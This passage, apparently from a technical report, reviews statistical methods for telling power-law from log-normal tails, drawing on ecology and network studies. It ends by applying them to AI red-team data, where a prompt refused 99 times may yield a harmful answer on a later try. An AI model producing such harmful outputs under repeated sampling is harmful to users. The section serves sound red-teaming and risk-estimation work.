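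Alroy has since taken nearly the opposite position on parameters, arguing in *Simple and robust models of ecological abundance* that two-parameter distributions overfit and that AICc penalises them too weakly. He compared eight established distributions with three new one-parameter ones on 3,095 local inventories. For the main test, he fitted each distribution to one inventory and used the fit to predict another that covered the same kind of organism in the same part of the world and had a similar number of species. He counted only comparisons in which one distribution made the second inventory at least 20 times as probable as the other did.

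One new distribution, the quarter-power, beat each older distribution in at least 80% of those comparisons, and another, the scaled odds, beat each in at least 71%. Predicting new data is a fairer test than fitting old data. The quarter-power has a single parameter, but it is not quite that simple, because its formula also contains a fixed power of four, which Alroy justifies partly by how closely it fits real counts.

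The upper tails of these two distributions could hardly be more different. Under the scaled odds, the share of species with at least x individuals is

S(x) = μ / (x + μ)

where μ is a fitted constant. For large x this is a power law with α = 1. Under the quarter-power, the share is

S(x) = 2 / (exp(g · x^(1/4)) + 1)

where g is a fitted constant. This eventually falls faster than any power law, and faster than any log-normal.

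Suppose both distributions give half of all species fewer than 10 individuals. The quarter-power then gives 6% of species at least 1,000 individuals, and the scaled odds only 1%. The scaled odds, which is the power law of the two, does not overtake the quarter-power until about 50,000 individuals, beyond most local inventories. Both distributions can therefore predict ordinary counts well but differ greatly in the far tail. The success of the scaled odds also suggests that the Zipf fails partly because it describes rare species poorly, so its failure can't rule out a power law among more abundant species.

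### A million microbes or a trillion

Extrapolation has caused more disagreement about microbes than about any other organisms. Ecologists usually count microbial species by sequencing a marker gene and treating each group of similar sequences as a species. Even the largest surveys sample a tiny fraction of the roughly 10³⁰ bacteria and archaea on Earth.

Locey and Lennon (2016), in *Scaling laws predict global microbial diversity*, combined data from 20,376 microbial sites and 14,862 tree, bird and mammal sites. The abundance of the most common species rose almost in proportion to the total number of individuals, across seven orders of magnitude. They extended this relationship to the whole planet to estimate the abundance of its most common microbe. If abundances are log-normal, that figure and the total number of cells are enough to estimate the number of species.

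The study's first estimate was about 3.2 trillion microbial species. Using published estimates for the most common microbes instead of the study's own extrapolation lowered it to about 390 billion. The two results differ by a factor of eight, but their standard errors were only about 7% and 1%. Those errors don't include uncertainty about which input to use or whether the log-normal holds so far beyond the data.

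Locey and Lennon acknowledged some of these difficulties. The Earth Microbiome Project dataset contained about 69,000 species when they kept only sequences that matched a reference library, and 5.6 million when they did not. They also estimated the total number of species at about 210 billion by directly extrapolating the relationship between species number and community size, but called this risky because it went 26 orders of magnitude beyond the data.

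Amy Willis replied later in 2016 that such extrapolations have no predictive power. A team led by Stilianos Louca reached a similar conclusion in *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity* (2019). They pooled thousands of samples from hundreds of environments into one global dataset and fitted a log-normal to it, instead of extending relationships found in individual communities. They estimated around a million species, about six orders of magnitude fewer than the earlier estimate.

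In *More support for Earth's massive microbiome* (2020), Lennon and Locey reanalysed Louca's data and again estimated a trillion or more species. The number of species in those data rose with community size to the power 0.51, which they considered comparable to the 0.47 in the Earth Microbiome Project. But over 26 orders of magnitude in community size, a difference of 0.04 in the exponent changes the predicted number of species by a factor of about eleven.

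Both sides accept a log-normal, and in the second round they used the same data. Their estimates differ a million-fold because they use the samples differently to infer the log-normal's parameters for the whole Earth. So agreeing on the family of distributions would not be enough to settle an extrapolation this long. Louca, Mazel and colleagues wrote in *Response to “Vast (but avoidable) underestimation of global biodiversity”*, part of a 2021 exchange about bacteria that live on animals, that only time would show whose assumptions had come closest.

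### Where agreement stops

In the large comparisons of plants and animals that used likelihood or a related measure, a power law consistently fitted the whole range of abundances poorly. Results for microbes are less consistent. *Exploring local and regional drivers of microbial biodiversity across freshwater ponds* (2026) found that a Zipf distribution fitted the bacteria in pond water best, a modified Zipf the bacteria in the mud, and a log-normal the fungi. *Linking hydrodynamic disturbances to microeukaryote biogeography* (2026) found that a log-normal fitted ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, in one estuary better than a log-series in summer, but that the two fitted about equally well in winter. Each of these microbial results comes from one small system, so they are better evidence that local conditions matter than that any one family of distributions is correct.

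Whether a log-series or a log-normal fits better depends largely on scale and on the penalty for extra parameters. In local surveys, the log-series fits better with a penalty, and the log-normal has a slight edge without one. The log-normal does much better in data pooled over oceans or the whole planet. The local and pooled data could be smaller and larger samples from one log-normal, as Preston thought. But Callaghan and colleagues suspect that local and global distributions differ in ways that random sampling can't explain, because species cluster in space and different processes dominate at different scales.

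Ecologists also disagree about how much the distribution's shape reveals about its causes. Baldridge and colleagues think a single community's counts usually contain too little information to identify the process behind them, whereas Alroy thinks simple one-parameter distributions can rule some processes out. *Fluctuating Growth Rates Link Turnover and Unevenness in Species‐Rich Communities* (2026) adds another candidate explanation, a model in which randomly varying growth rates and a small constant inflow produce a modified power law, much as a small addition at each step does in Gibrat's process. Ulrich and colleagues (2025), in a review drawing on 1,153 publications, report that even the practical value of abundance distributions is still disputed.

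The upper tail has had the least attention. The comparisons that included a power law fitted it to every species, so the many rare ones largely determined the result. None fitted it only above a threshold, which is where Clauset and colleagues say power laws usually hold. Few local surveys could support such a test, since a site with 50 species has only five in its top tenth.

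## Testing a log-normal against a power law

Clauset and colleagues proposed a procedure for testing whether data follow a power law only above a threshold, which the ecological comparisons did not test. The analyst estimates the threshold and the tail exponent, checks whether a power law could plausibly have produced the values above the threshold, and then compares the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal. According to Corral and González (2018), in *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, many authors who say they use the procedure only fit the exponent.

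### Fitting the exponent

Suppose the analyst already knows the threshold u, and k observations exceed it. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the tail exponent α is then given by

1/α = (1/k) · Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

where the sum runs over the exceedances. This is the Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975. The quantity ln(x/u) is called a log-excess, and it measures how far an exceedance lies above the threshold on a logarithmic scale. The estimate of 1/α is simply the average log-excess. If that average is 0.91, α is 1.10. Clauset and colleagues suggest having at least 50 exceedances before trusting the result.

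To extrapolate, the analyst extends the fitted line. If k of n observations exceed u, the severity that a share p of outputs exceeds is about

u · (k / np)^(1/α)

Hill's formula returns an exponent, α, whether or not the data follow a power law. For a very large sample from the log-normal in the worked example (μ = 0, σ = 2), α is 1.06 when fitted to the data above the 90th percentile, 1.48 above the 99th and 1.81 above the 99.9th. The resulting estimates of the one-in-a-million severity are about 700,000, 54,000 and 22,000. The true value is 13,000, so an analyst who used the top tenth of the data would overestimate it about fiftyfold and still report a small standard error.

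The formula also depends on where the severity scale starts. Belzile and Davison (2026) note in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that adding the same amount to the severity of every harm changes the estimated exponent. They describe a common alternative, the generalized Pareto distribution, which avoids this problem and can also fit exponential tails and tails with an upper limit. However, when α is 1.10, its standard error for 1/α is about twice as large as Hill's.

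### Choosing the threshold

A threshold set too low lets in observations that don't belong to the tail and biases the estimate of the exponent, while one set too high leaves too few observations for a good estimate. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and point out that analysts often ignore the uncertainty in their choice afterwards.

Clauset and colleagues try every observed value as a threshold. For each one, they fit α and calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions above that threshold. They keep the threshold with the smallest distance, a method that *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) calls the minimum distance selection procedure. In their simulations with a known threshold, the method recovered it well when about 1,000 or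 more observations lay above it.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is not very sensitive to the far tail, where both cumulative distributions are close to 1. *Powerlaw* (2013), which describes a software package for these methods, mentions the Anderson–Darling distance as an alternative that gives the extremes more weight. But Clauset and colleagues found that using this distance gave thresholds at least ten times too high, which can leave very little data to fit.

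Corral and González object that nobody has shown why minimising the distance should find a meaningful threshold. They also report that the full procedure rejected simulated data with a genuine power-law tail. They instead look for the widest range of values over which a power law fits acceptably.

### Checking whether a power law is plausible

Even the best-fitting power law may fit badly. To check, the analyst simulates many data sets that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it. The analyst chooses a threshold and exponent for each simulated data set, the same way as for the real data, and records the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets that fit worse than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less, and recommend about 2,500 simulations to make it accurate to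 two decimal places.

They applied this check to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws, and 17 passed. A pass is weak evidence when there are few exceedances, because almost any smooth tail would pass. Virkar and Clauset (2014), in *Power-Law Distributions in Binned Empirical Data*, adapted the procedure to data that record only how many observations fall in each range. They tested it on simulated log-normal values above 16, about the 89th percentile of that distribution. The average p-value stayed above 0.1 until the samples had around 300 values.

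### Vuong's test and its three verdicts

A data set can pass this check and still fit a log-normal just as well. The last step is therefore a likelihood ratio test. The analyst fits both distributions to the same exceedances and adds up the differences in log-likelihood:

R = Σ [ln f_P(xᵢ) − ln f_L(xᵢ)]

Here f_P is the fitted power-law density and f_L is the fitted log-normal density, both restricted to values above u. A positive R favours the power law, and a negative R favours the log-normal.

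The sign of R could be due to chance, and in 1989 the econometrician Quang Vuong worked out how to allow for this. R is a sum of k separate terms, one per exceedance, so its standard error is about s√k, where s is the standard deviation of those terms. Dividing R by s√k gives a score that follows a standard normal distribution when the two models are equally good, and the analyst can read a p-value from it. If the p-value is below 0.1, the test favours the distribution indicated by the sign. Otherwise the result is "undecided".

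Allowing a third verdict, that the data can't distinguish the two distributions, prevents many mistakes. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, the sign of the log-likelihood ratio alone often favored the wrong distribution in samples of moderate size. When they accepted the sign only if its p-value was below 0.05, the error rate fell to a few in a thousand.

An undecided result is also very common. Among the 24 data sets, the test ruled out the log-normal only for the sizes of files sent over the web, and there the power law had already failed the plausibility check. The test was undecided for city populations, the intensity of wars and deaths in terrorist attacks. *Scale-free networks are rare* used the same test on 927 network data sets. The log-normal did better in 45%, the power law did better in 12%, and 43% were undecided. The power law did this badly even though each comparison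 used the threshold that suited it best.

### The test looks for a bend

The difficulty is easier to see in the log-excesses. Write y for ln(x/u). If severity has a power-law tail above u, the probability that a log-excess is greater than y is

(u·e^y / u)^(−α) = e^(−αy)

This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. If severity is log-normal, the log-excesses follow the upper end of a bell curve instead. Substituting x = u·e^y into the log-normal density shows that the density of y is proportional to

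exp(−a·y − b·y²), with a = (ln u − μ)/σ² and b = 1/(2σ²)

The logarithm of this density is a straight line with slope −a, minus a bend of size b. When b is zero, the distribution is exponential with α = a, which is the power law. So above a threshold, choosing between the two families means deciding whether b is zero.

A log-normal always has a positive b, but b can be as small as we like. If σ grows without limit while μ falls so that (ln u − μ)/σ² stays equal to α, the log-normal above u approaches a power law with exponent α. With σ = 10 and α = 1.10, the median severity would be about 10⁴⁸ times smaller than the threshold. That is implausible for real harms, but above the threshold this log-normal is hard to tell from a power law. After a thousandfold increase in severity, its density is only about 21% below the power law's.

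A power law is therefore a limiting case of the truncated log-normal, which is the log-normal cut off at u. *Truncated lognormal distributions and scaling in the size of naturally defined population* (2019) concludes that, over the same range, the best-fitting log-normal always has a likelihood at least as high as the best-fitting power law. The only open question is whether the improvement is significant.

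The choice between the two models can depend on how the analyst counts parameters. Above the threshold, the power law has one parameter and the log-normal has two, so a penalty for extra parameters favors the power law. To describe the whole data set, the analyst instead compares a single log-normal, which has two parameters, with a log-normal body joined to a power-law tail, which has four. The penalty then favors the log-normal, although the difference in log-likelihood is the same.

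This relationship is also a problem for Vuong's test, which assumes that neither family contains the other. Clauset and colleagues explain that if one does, and the smaller family is correct, the two fitted distributions become nearly identical as the sample grows. R and s then no longer meaningfully measure a difference, and the usual p-value no longer applies. They use a corrected version of the test for a power law with an exponential cutoff, which plainly includes the pure power law, but treat the log-normal as a separate family.

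R would never be positive if the search for the best log-normal could run to the limit, so a positive R means that the search stopped early or that the software restricted μ and σ. The power law beat the log-normal in 12% of the network data sets, and this must be partly due to such limits on the search. Restricting μ and σ can be sensible, since few people would take seriously a log-normal with a median 10⁴⁸ times below the threshold. But the result then depends partly on which log-normals the analyst considers reasonable.

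### The optimal test

A better test uses the coefficient of variation of the log-excesses, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Under a power law, the log-excesses are exponentially distributed, so the coefficient is 1 whatever the value of α. Under a log-normal, they follow the upper end of a bell curve, and the coefficient is below 1 because the largest values, which contribute most to the standard deviation, are rarer than in an exponential distribution.

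In 1999 Joan del Castillo and Pedro Puig proved that a test based on this one number is the "uniformly most powerful unbiased" test of an exponential distribution against a truncated normal. An unbiased test is at least as likely to reject the power law when it is false as when it is true. Among all unbiased tests with the same rate of false rejections, this one has the best chance of detecting the bend, whatever the bend's size. Malevergne and colleagues applied the test to the dispute over city sizes. Earlier tests in that dispute were designed to detect any departure from a log-normal, so they had little power to detect a power-law tail in particular.

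The analyst calculates the coefficient of variation of the log-excesses, then does the same for many simulated exponential samples of the same size. Values above 1 count as 1, because in that case no log-normal fits better than its power-law limit. If the observed value is below the 5th percentile of the simulated ones, the analyst rejects the power law in favour of the log-normal. The test doesn't require estimates of μ, σ or α.

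Corral and González also use the upper end of the range. A coefficient above the 95th percentile is evidence against the power law, but it means the tail bends upwards, which a log-normal can't explain either. They also point out that the test can reject the power law but can never reject the log-normal outright, since the power law is a limiting case of the log-normal.

Malevergne and colleagues ran the test on American cities in the 2000 census, starting with the largest and adding smaller ones. They could not reject a power law with an exponent of about 1.4 for the 1,000 or so largest cities. When they included many more, the p-value became very small and the log-normal fit better. Hill's estimate also supported a power law for the largest 1,000 cities, over which it stayed roughly level. In samples simulated from a log-normal with σ = 1.25, it never levelled off.

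They concluded that the power law held "indubitably" for the largest cities. Failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't normally justify such confidence, but this test had a good chance of detecting a single log-normal that described all cities. Under that log-normal, the squared coefficient of variation for the 1,000 largest cities, roughly the top 5%, would be about 0.79, more than three standard errors below 1. The failure to reject is therefore strong evidence against a single log-normal for every city, but it doesn't rule out a log-normal with a larger σ that describes only the big ones. Clauset and colleagues compared the two families only above a threshold of about 52,000 people, which left 580 cities, and their result was inconclusive.

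Analysts usually repeat the test at many thresholds, but a long run without a rejection is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same largest observations appear in every test. In *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails*, del Castillo, Daoudi and Lockhart (2011) show that if the log-excesses are exponential and raising the threshold discards half of them, the coefficients of variation before and after have a correlation of about 0.71. They propose combining several thresholds into one statistic, which adds up the coefficients' squared distances from 1 and gives more weight to thresholds with more exceedances.

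### How many exceedances the test needs

The same paper gives the standard error needed to work out sample sizes. For n exponential log-excesses, the coefficient of variation is approximately normal around 1, with a standard error of 1/√n. Its square therefore has a standard error of about 2/√n. For a log-normal, the squared coefficient above the 90th percentile, calculated from the normal distribution, is 0.755, which is 0.245 below 1. Two standard errors, 4/√n, equal that gap when n is about 270. Only a tenth of observations exceed the 90th percentile, so the whole sample must have about 2,700.

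| Threshold | Squared coefficient of variation under a log-normal | Exceedances needed | Observations needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 0.755 | 270 | 2,700 |
| 99th percentile | 0.843 | 650 | 65,000 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.884 | 1,200 | 1.2 million |

Each tenfold step into the tail multiplies the required sample by about 20. A factor of ten comes from the scarcity of exceedances. The remaining factor of about two arises because the log-normal looks more like a power law further out, as its log-excesses become closer to exponential, although the exponent keeps rising. Belzile and Davison note that the upper tail of a normal distribution approaches this exponential limit so slowly that, for practical purposes, it never reaches it. If the approach were faster, the last column would grow even faster.

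These figures don't depend on μ or σ. A larger σ makes a log-normal look straighter on log-log axes, but it also spreads the exceedances over a wider range of severities, which makes the bend easier to detect. If the analyst sets the threshold at a fixed percentile, the two effects cancel exactly.

The figures are also somewhat low, because when the expected gap is exactly two standard errors, about half of all samples will show a smaller one. An 80% chance of rejecting the power law above the 99th percentile, at the usual 5% level, requires about 800 exceedances, or 80,000 observations. These estimates all assume independent observations, exactly measured severities and no thinning. Each exceedance may also take many prompts to find.

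If the severities of the developer's 5,000 graded outputs really are log-normal, the test would reject a power law above the 90th percentile, where there are 500 exceedances, about 97% of the time. That rejection shows only that no power law starts at the 90th percentile. One could still start at the 99th, where the developer has 50 exceedances and the test would detect the bend only about one time in ten. An extrapolation to one-in-a-million harms depends on that outer part of the tail.

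### Why a power law is harder to confirm

Virkar and Clauset compared how much data it takes to identify a log-normal and a power law correctly. They simulated data from a power law with α = 1.5 and from a log-normal with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, binned the values, and ran Vuong's test. Fewer than 200 observations were enough to reject the power law when the data were log-normal, but it took about 20,000 to reliably favour the power law when the data followed one.

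They attribute the difference to the log-normal's ability to approximate a power law, which it can do as closely as necessary with a large enough σ. More data from a true power law rule out more of the strongly bent log-normals, but some straighter ones always remain. A power law has no bend, so a clear bend in the data soon counts against it.

Neither the figure of 200 nor the figure of 20,000 applies directly to the far tail. If the bins for the log-normal data started at 1, as they did for the power law, the threshold was near the 44th percentile. There the squared coefficient of variation is about 0.54, and the optimal test would need only about 80 exceedances. The figure of 200 describes how easy it is to see the bend in the body of a log-normal, and seeing it at the 99th percentile is much harder. The figure of 20,000, the sample size at which the power law wins, depends on how far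 the fitting software could search, because an unrestricted log-normal can never fit worse than a power law.

Coarse data make both tasks harder. Virkar and Clauset calculate that, for steep power laws with α above 2, estimating the exponent to the same precision can require nearly eight times as many observations with bins that each span a factor of ten as with bins that each span a factor of two.

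Log-normals that the test fails to reject can still give very different forecasts from the power law. Suppose the developer's 5,000 severities follow a power law with α = 1.10 above 13, so that 500 of them exceed it. Take a truncated log-normal with the same average log-excess, for which 13 would be the 99.9th percentile. According to the table, separating such a log-normal from a power law takes about 1,200 exceedances, so 500 are not enough. The one-in-a-million severity is about 51,000 under this log-normal and 450,000 under the power law. Failing to find a bend in 500 exceedances therefore leaves at least a ninefold uncertainty in the forecast, in addition to the uncertainty about α.

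That log-normal can't describe the rest of the data, because it would put only 0.1% of outputs above 13, where the sample has 10%. An analyst who assumes that one log-normal must fit both the body and the tail can therefore rule it out. *Discerning the Form of the Dense Core Mass Function* (Swift and Beaumont, 2009) shows how much this assumption helps. It examines whether the masses of dense cores, the clumps of gas in which stars form, are log-normal throughout or have a power-law tail. In its simulations, about 500 cores were enough to rule out a pure log-normal with 95% confidence, as long as the survey could detect cores down to half the typical mass. Only about 55 of those 500 would be in the power-law tail. The other 445 constrained μ and σ, so the log-normal could no longer be straightened to match the tail.

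Swift and Beaumont had more trouble ruling out a power-law tail when the data were log-normal than ruling out a log-normal when the data followed a power law, the opposite of what Virkar and Clauset found. Their procedure fitted the power law's threshold from the data, and the fitted threshold was higher in larger log-normal samples, which made the log-normal's bend harder to detect. When they tied the threshold to the typical mass, the extra difficulty disappeared. They then analysed 14 published surveys, none with more than 170 usable cores, and for most of them neither distribution fitted significantly better.

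## How the tests perform on thinned samples

The sample-size requirements for these tests assume that the analyst sees every observation at its full size, which is not true of a thinned sample. *Subsampling scaling* (Levina and Priesemann, 2017) describes the same problem in disease outbreaks, where some cases go unreported, and in brain recordings, which pick up only a small fraction of the neurons involved in a burst of activity.

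In *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions*, Sormunen, Leskelä and Saramäki (2024) simulated data from known distributions, thinned them, and checked whether two standard methods could still identify the power laws. The paper is mainly about networks, but the mathematics is the same. A node's number of links corresponds to a species' abundance, and thinning removes links at random.

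### What thinning does to each distribution

Thinning at a sampling rate r shrinks a large count m to about rm. Far out in the tail, the share of counts above x in the sample is therefore about the share above x/r in the full data. For a power law, that share is proportional to (x/r)^(−α) = r^α · x^(−α), so thinning lowers the tail curve but doesn't change its exponent.

Small counts behave differently because whether they appear at all depends on chance. Suppose the full data follow a power law with α = 2 that starts at 1, so that a count of 1 is 8 times as common as a count of 2. After thinning to a tenth, that ratio rises to about 23. A count of 10 is also 8 times as common as a count of 20 in the full data, but thinning raises that ratio only to about 9.3. On log-log axes, the thinned curve is too steep at small counts and gradually approaches the original slope at larger ones.

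*Sampling properties of random graphs* (Stumpf and Wiuf, 2005) shows that a thinned power law is no longer a power law, although its tail runs parallel to the original. The distortion is worse for steeper power laws and lower sampling rates. But *Topological and statistical analyses of gene regulatory networks* (2018) concludes that parts of scale-free networks are themselves scale-free. Some of this disagreement is over definitions, since Stumpf and Wiuf accept that the claim holds if "scale-free" refers only to the tail.

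A thinned log-normal isn't exactly log-normal either, and it tends to look straighter on log-log axes. One reason is that thinning can remove its hump, as in the earlier example of 1,000 species. For random networks, whose link counts form a bell curve, *Deducing topology of protein-protein interaction networks from experimentally measured sub-networks* gives the rule of thumb that the peak vanishes once the average observed count drops below 2. Another reason is that the plot covers a shorter range, because the largest counts are now a tenth of their former size. A log-normal bends gradually across its range, so with σ = 2 the total change in slope over the visible curve falls by about 0.58. *The effects of incomplete protein interaction data on structural and evolutionary inferences* reports a similar effect in a real protein network, where the low counts looked more like a power law as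 the sampling rate fell.

### The two methods

The first method is Clauset's likelihood-based procedure with the criteria added by *Scale-free networks are rare*. A sample shows strong evidence for a power law if it meets four conditions. The fitted α must lie between 1 and 2, at least 50 observations must lie above the threshold, the power law must pass the plausibility check, and none of four alternatives, including the log-normal, may fit significantly better. Sormunen and colleagues also tried a looser standard that requires only one of the last two conditions.

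The extreme-value method comes from *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2018). The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect real networks to follow an exact power law above any threshold, so they counted every regularly varying distribution as a power law, whatever it looks like at smaller values. On this definition, 49% of the undirected networks they examined had power-law link counts, and they concluded that such networks are not rare.

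This broad definition makes a conventional significance test impossible. Voitalov and colleagues give the example of a distribution that is flat except for a power-law tail containing one observation in 5,000. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain nothing from the tail. Conversely, a power law with a distant exponential cutoff is not regularly varying, but it looks as if it is in any sample too small to reach the cutoff.

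Voitalov and colleagues therefore rely on estimates of the tail index, ξ, which equals 1/α for a power law and 0 for a log-normal. They use Hill's estimator along with the moments and kernel estimators, which can also return zero or negative values. The method classifies a sample as a power law if all three estimates exceed 1/4, which corresponds to an α below 4, as not a power law if any estimate is zero or negative, and as "hardly power-law" otherwise. They say that the cutoff of 1/4 is arbitrary.

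### Opposite errors

For most distributions, Sormunen and colleagues drew 100,000 counts, thinned them to as little as a tenth, and repeated this 20 times for each combination of settings. For the log-normal with σ = 2, they started from 10,000 counts because larger samples took too much computing. Twenty repetitions can reveal a high error rate but not a low one, since a method that is right all 20 times could still have an error rate of up to about 14%.

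The stretched exponential in the table has the survival function exp(−(λx)^β). Its tail is heavier when β is smaller, but always lighter than a power law's.

| True distribution | Thinned samples with strong evidence for a power law (likelihood-based method) | Thinned samples classified as a power law (extreme-value method) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | Under half | All |
| Exponential | None | None |
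| Stretched exponential, β = 0.5 or more | None | None |
| Stretched exponential, β = 0.3 | None | Most |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | None | Some |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.3 | None | Most |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | Some | Most |

The likelihood-based method misses true power laws mainly because it sets the threshold too low. Thinning leaves most of the data at the smallest counts, which then dominate the search for a threshold. For power laws with α close to 2, the procedure consistently chose a threshold of 1, which includes the whole distorted region. The fitted exponent was then often outside the permitted range, and the power law was more likely to fail the plausibility check.

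Dropping the rule about the exponent corrected the results for few of these samples and produced more false power laws. Dropping the plausibility check worked better but caused a few more errors on log-normals with σ = 2. The likelihood ratio test performed best of the individual criteria. When the original power law started at a higher count, there were few small values for thinning to distort, and every estimator recovered the exponent accurately even after thinning to a tenth.

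Starting with a million counts instead of 100,000 improved the estimates of the exponent only slightly. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (Wang, 2026) offers a likely explanation. It proves that, in two network models, a close relative of Clauset's procedure puts the threshold where the bias from small counts is about as large as the sampling error. The two shrink together as the data grow, so the bias never becomes negligible relative to the sampling error. In simulated networks where new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, with α = 3, the usual 95% interval contained the true exponent only 52% of the time with 10,000 nodes and 58% with a million.

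### Why log-normals pass as power laws

The extreme-value method's mistakes have a different cause, which is easiest to see in the moments estimator. Let H be the average log-excess, which is Hill's estimate of 1/α, and let c be the coefficient of variation of the log-excesses. The formula then simplifies to

ξ = H + ½ · (1 − 1/c²)

Under a power law, c is 1, so the second term is zero and ξ equals H. Under a log-normal, c is below 1, so the second term is negative, but it is small. Above the 99th percentile, c² is 0.843 for every log-normal, so the second term is about −0.09. H is about 0.34σ at the same threshold. The estimate of ξ is therefore about 0.25 for σ = 1, which is right at the cutoff, and about 0.35 for σ = 1.3 and 0.58 for σ = 2, which are well above it.

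No amount of extra data above the 99th percentile would change these values. But with enough exceedances, the optimal test, which uses only c, can detect the bend there for any σ. The extreme-value method can therefore misclassify a log-normal even when the data contain enough information to reject a power law.

A higher threshold lowers the estimate, but very slowly. Sormunen and colleagues measured this with a local tail index, the derivative of (1 − F(x))/f(x), where F is the cumulative distribution function and f is the density. The index is 1/α everywhere for an exact power law, but falls towards zero for a log-normal. For a log-normal with μ = 2 and σ = 1, it drops below 1/4 at a value of about 73, which roughly one draw in 90 exceeds. With σ = 2, it drops below 1/4 at about 17 million, which one draw in 8 trillion exceeds.

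By the same formula, about one draw in 47,000 falls beyond the crossing when σ = 1.3. A sample of 100,000 would have about two such draws, so the method's failure on most of these log-normals is unsurprising.

An analyst would get little warning of the mistake, because with σ = 2 the three estimates tended to lie close together, and Voitalov and colleagues treat such agreement as grounds for confidence. They tested their estimators on several simulated distributions, but not on a log-normal.

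### Errors that were there before thinning

Thinning makes log-normals look straighter, but it did not cause most of these false power-law verdicts. When the extreme-value method failed on a thinned log-normal, it had usually failed on the original too. For some log-normals with σ = 1, the method did better after thinning.

That improvement might have occurred only because thinned samples contain fewer observations. Sormunen and colleagues therefore calculated what each estimator would give with unlimited data. The part of the tail in which the estimates stay below 1/4 usually grew slightly as the sampling rate fell, so the improvement was probably at least partly real. At a sampling rate of 1%, however, the moments and kernel estimates began to vary widely between neighbouring thresholds, because nearly all the counts were very small.

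The likelihood-based tests changed in the other direction. When Sormunen and colleagues compared the same share of the tail at different sampling rates, the thinned log-normals were closer to their best-fitting power laws, and the likelihood ratio gave weaker evidence for the log-normal. The effect was small for moderate thinning and shrank farther out in the tail.

If the extreme-value method finds no power law, that result is fairly reliable, but if it finds one, the data may still come from a log-normal with a large σ. When the likelihood-based method fails to find strong evidence for a power law in thinned data, that is only weak evidence against one, because true power laws often fail this test too. A log-normal with σ = 2, as in the worked example of AI harms, is the hardest case in the table because both methods sometimes misclassify it as a power law.

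Real data can contain correlations that the simulations left out. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns that the standard tests assume independent observations, so correlations can lead an analyst to reject a true power law.

### Correcting for thinning

Sormunen and colleagues left for future work whether other tests could fill the gap. Researchers have proposed several corrections for thinning, but these don't address the choice between a log-normal and a power law.

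Levina and Priesemann's correction uses the fact that thinning mostly rescales large counts. If P is the full distribution and P_r the distribution after thinning at rate r, then for large s

P(s) ≈ r · P_r(rs)

An analyst can thin the data further at several rates, rescale each result in this way, and see whether the curves coincide. In simulations, this test distinguished systems whose power law extends to the size of the whole system from systems where an exponential cutoff came much earlier. It would not distinguish a power law from a broad log-normal, because a log-normal's large counts rescale in the same way, so its curves would also coincide.

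*Estimation of Global Network Statistics from Incomplete Data* (2014) predicts a whole network's distribution of link counts from an incomplete sample. Wang's correction instead removes the small-count bias from the fitted exponent. One model it covers has Poisson counts whose means follow a power law, which is very nearly a thinned power law. But using the correction requires knowing the model. When Wang changed the distribution of the means slightly, the corrected exponents were still more accurate on average, but predictions of how well the network would hold together became worse in two of the three variants. Wang also notes that a close fit is not a comparison with competing tails.

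In *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling*, Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico (2026) also treat observed counts as Poisson samples of hidden rates, in data ranging from texts to microbes. They assume that the hidden rates have a power-law-like tail and check that its exponent is similar across samples from the same source, but they don't test that tail against a log-normal.

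A more direct approach would be to build thinning into both candidates before comparing them. For the log-normal, this gives the Poisson log-normal that ecologists already use. For a power law whose expected counts start at x₀, Voitalov and colleagues give the probability of observing n as

P(n) = α · x₀^α · Γ(n − α, x₀) / n!

where Γ(·, ·) is the upper incomplete gamma function. An analyst could fit both to the same counts and compare their likelihoods without discarding the small ones. If the power law holds only above a threshold, the fit also needs a model for the values below it, because thinning mixes the two groups. This would remove the distortion at small counts, but it would not add any large observations, and the bend that separates the two tails would still take as many exceedances to detect.

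## What red-team data are a sample of

The sample sizes and error rates in the last two sections assume random sampling from some population. Ecologists can usually identify that population. For a light trap, it is the moths within reach, which already belong to species. A red team's file of prompts, outputs and severity grades contains no obvious counterpart to a species.

A developer who wants to borrow the ecologists' methods therefore has to decide what counts as a species. It could be a prompt, a failure mode (a distinct kind of harmful behaviour, which many prompts may produce) or a single harmful event. The choice determines what is missing from the sample and whether thinning is related to severity.

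### Prompts as species

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets 99 refusals may get a harmful answer on the hundredth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a single answer to it shows a given behaviour:

p(q) = Pr[B(o) = 1]

Here o is a random output of the model for prompt q, and B(o) is 1 if o shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

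If we treat each prompt as a species and each harmful answer as an individual, the elicitation probability p is the abundance and thinning applies directly. When a tester collects n answers to a prompt, the chance that none is harmful is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 answers, a prompt with p = 1% has a 37% chance of looking harmless, the same as the chance that a 1% sample misses a species with 100 individuals. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a tester can't resolve probabilities between 0 and 1/n, which amounts to Preston's veil line.

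Unlike Corbet, who could not count the butterfly species he had failed to catch, a tester can count the prompts that never produced harm, because every prompt tried is on record. Schaeffer and colleagues use that count in their fits, choosing a curve that puts the observed share of prompts below the limit of resolution.

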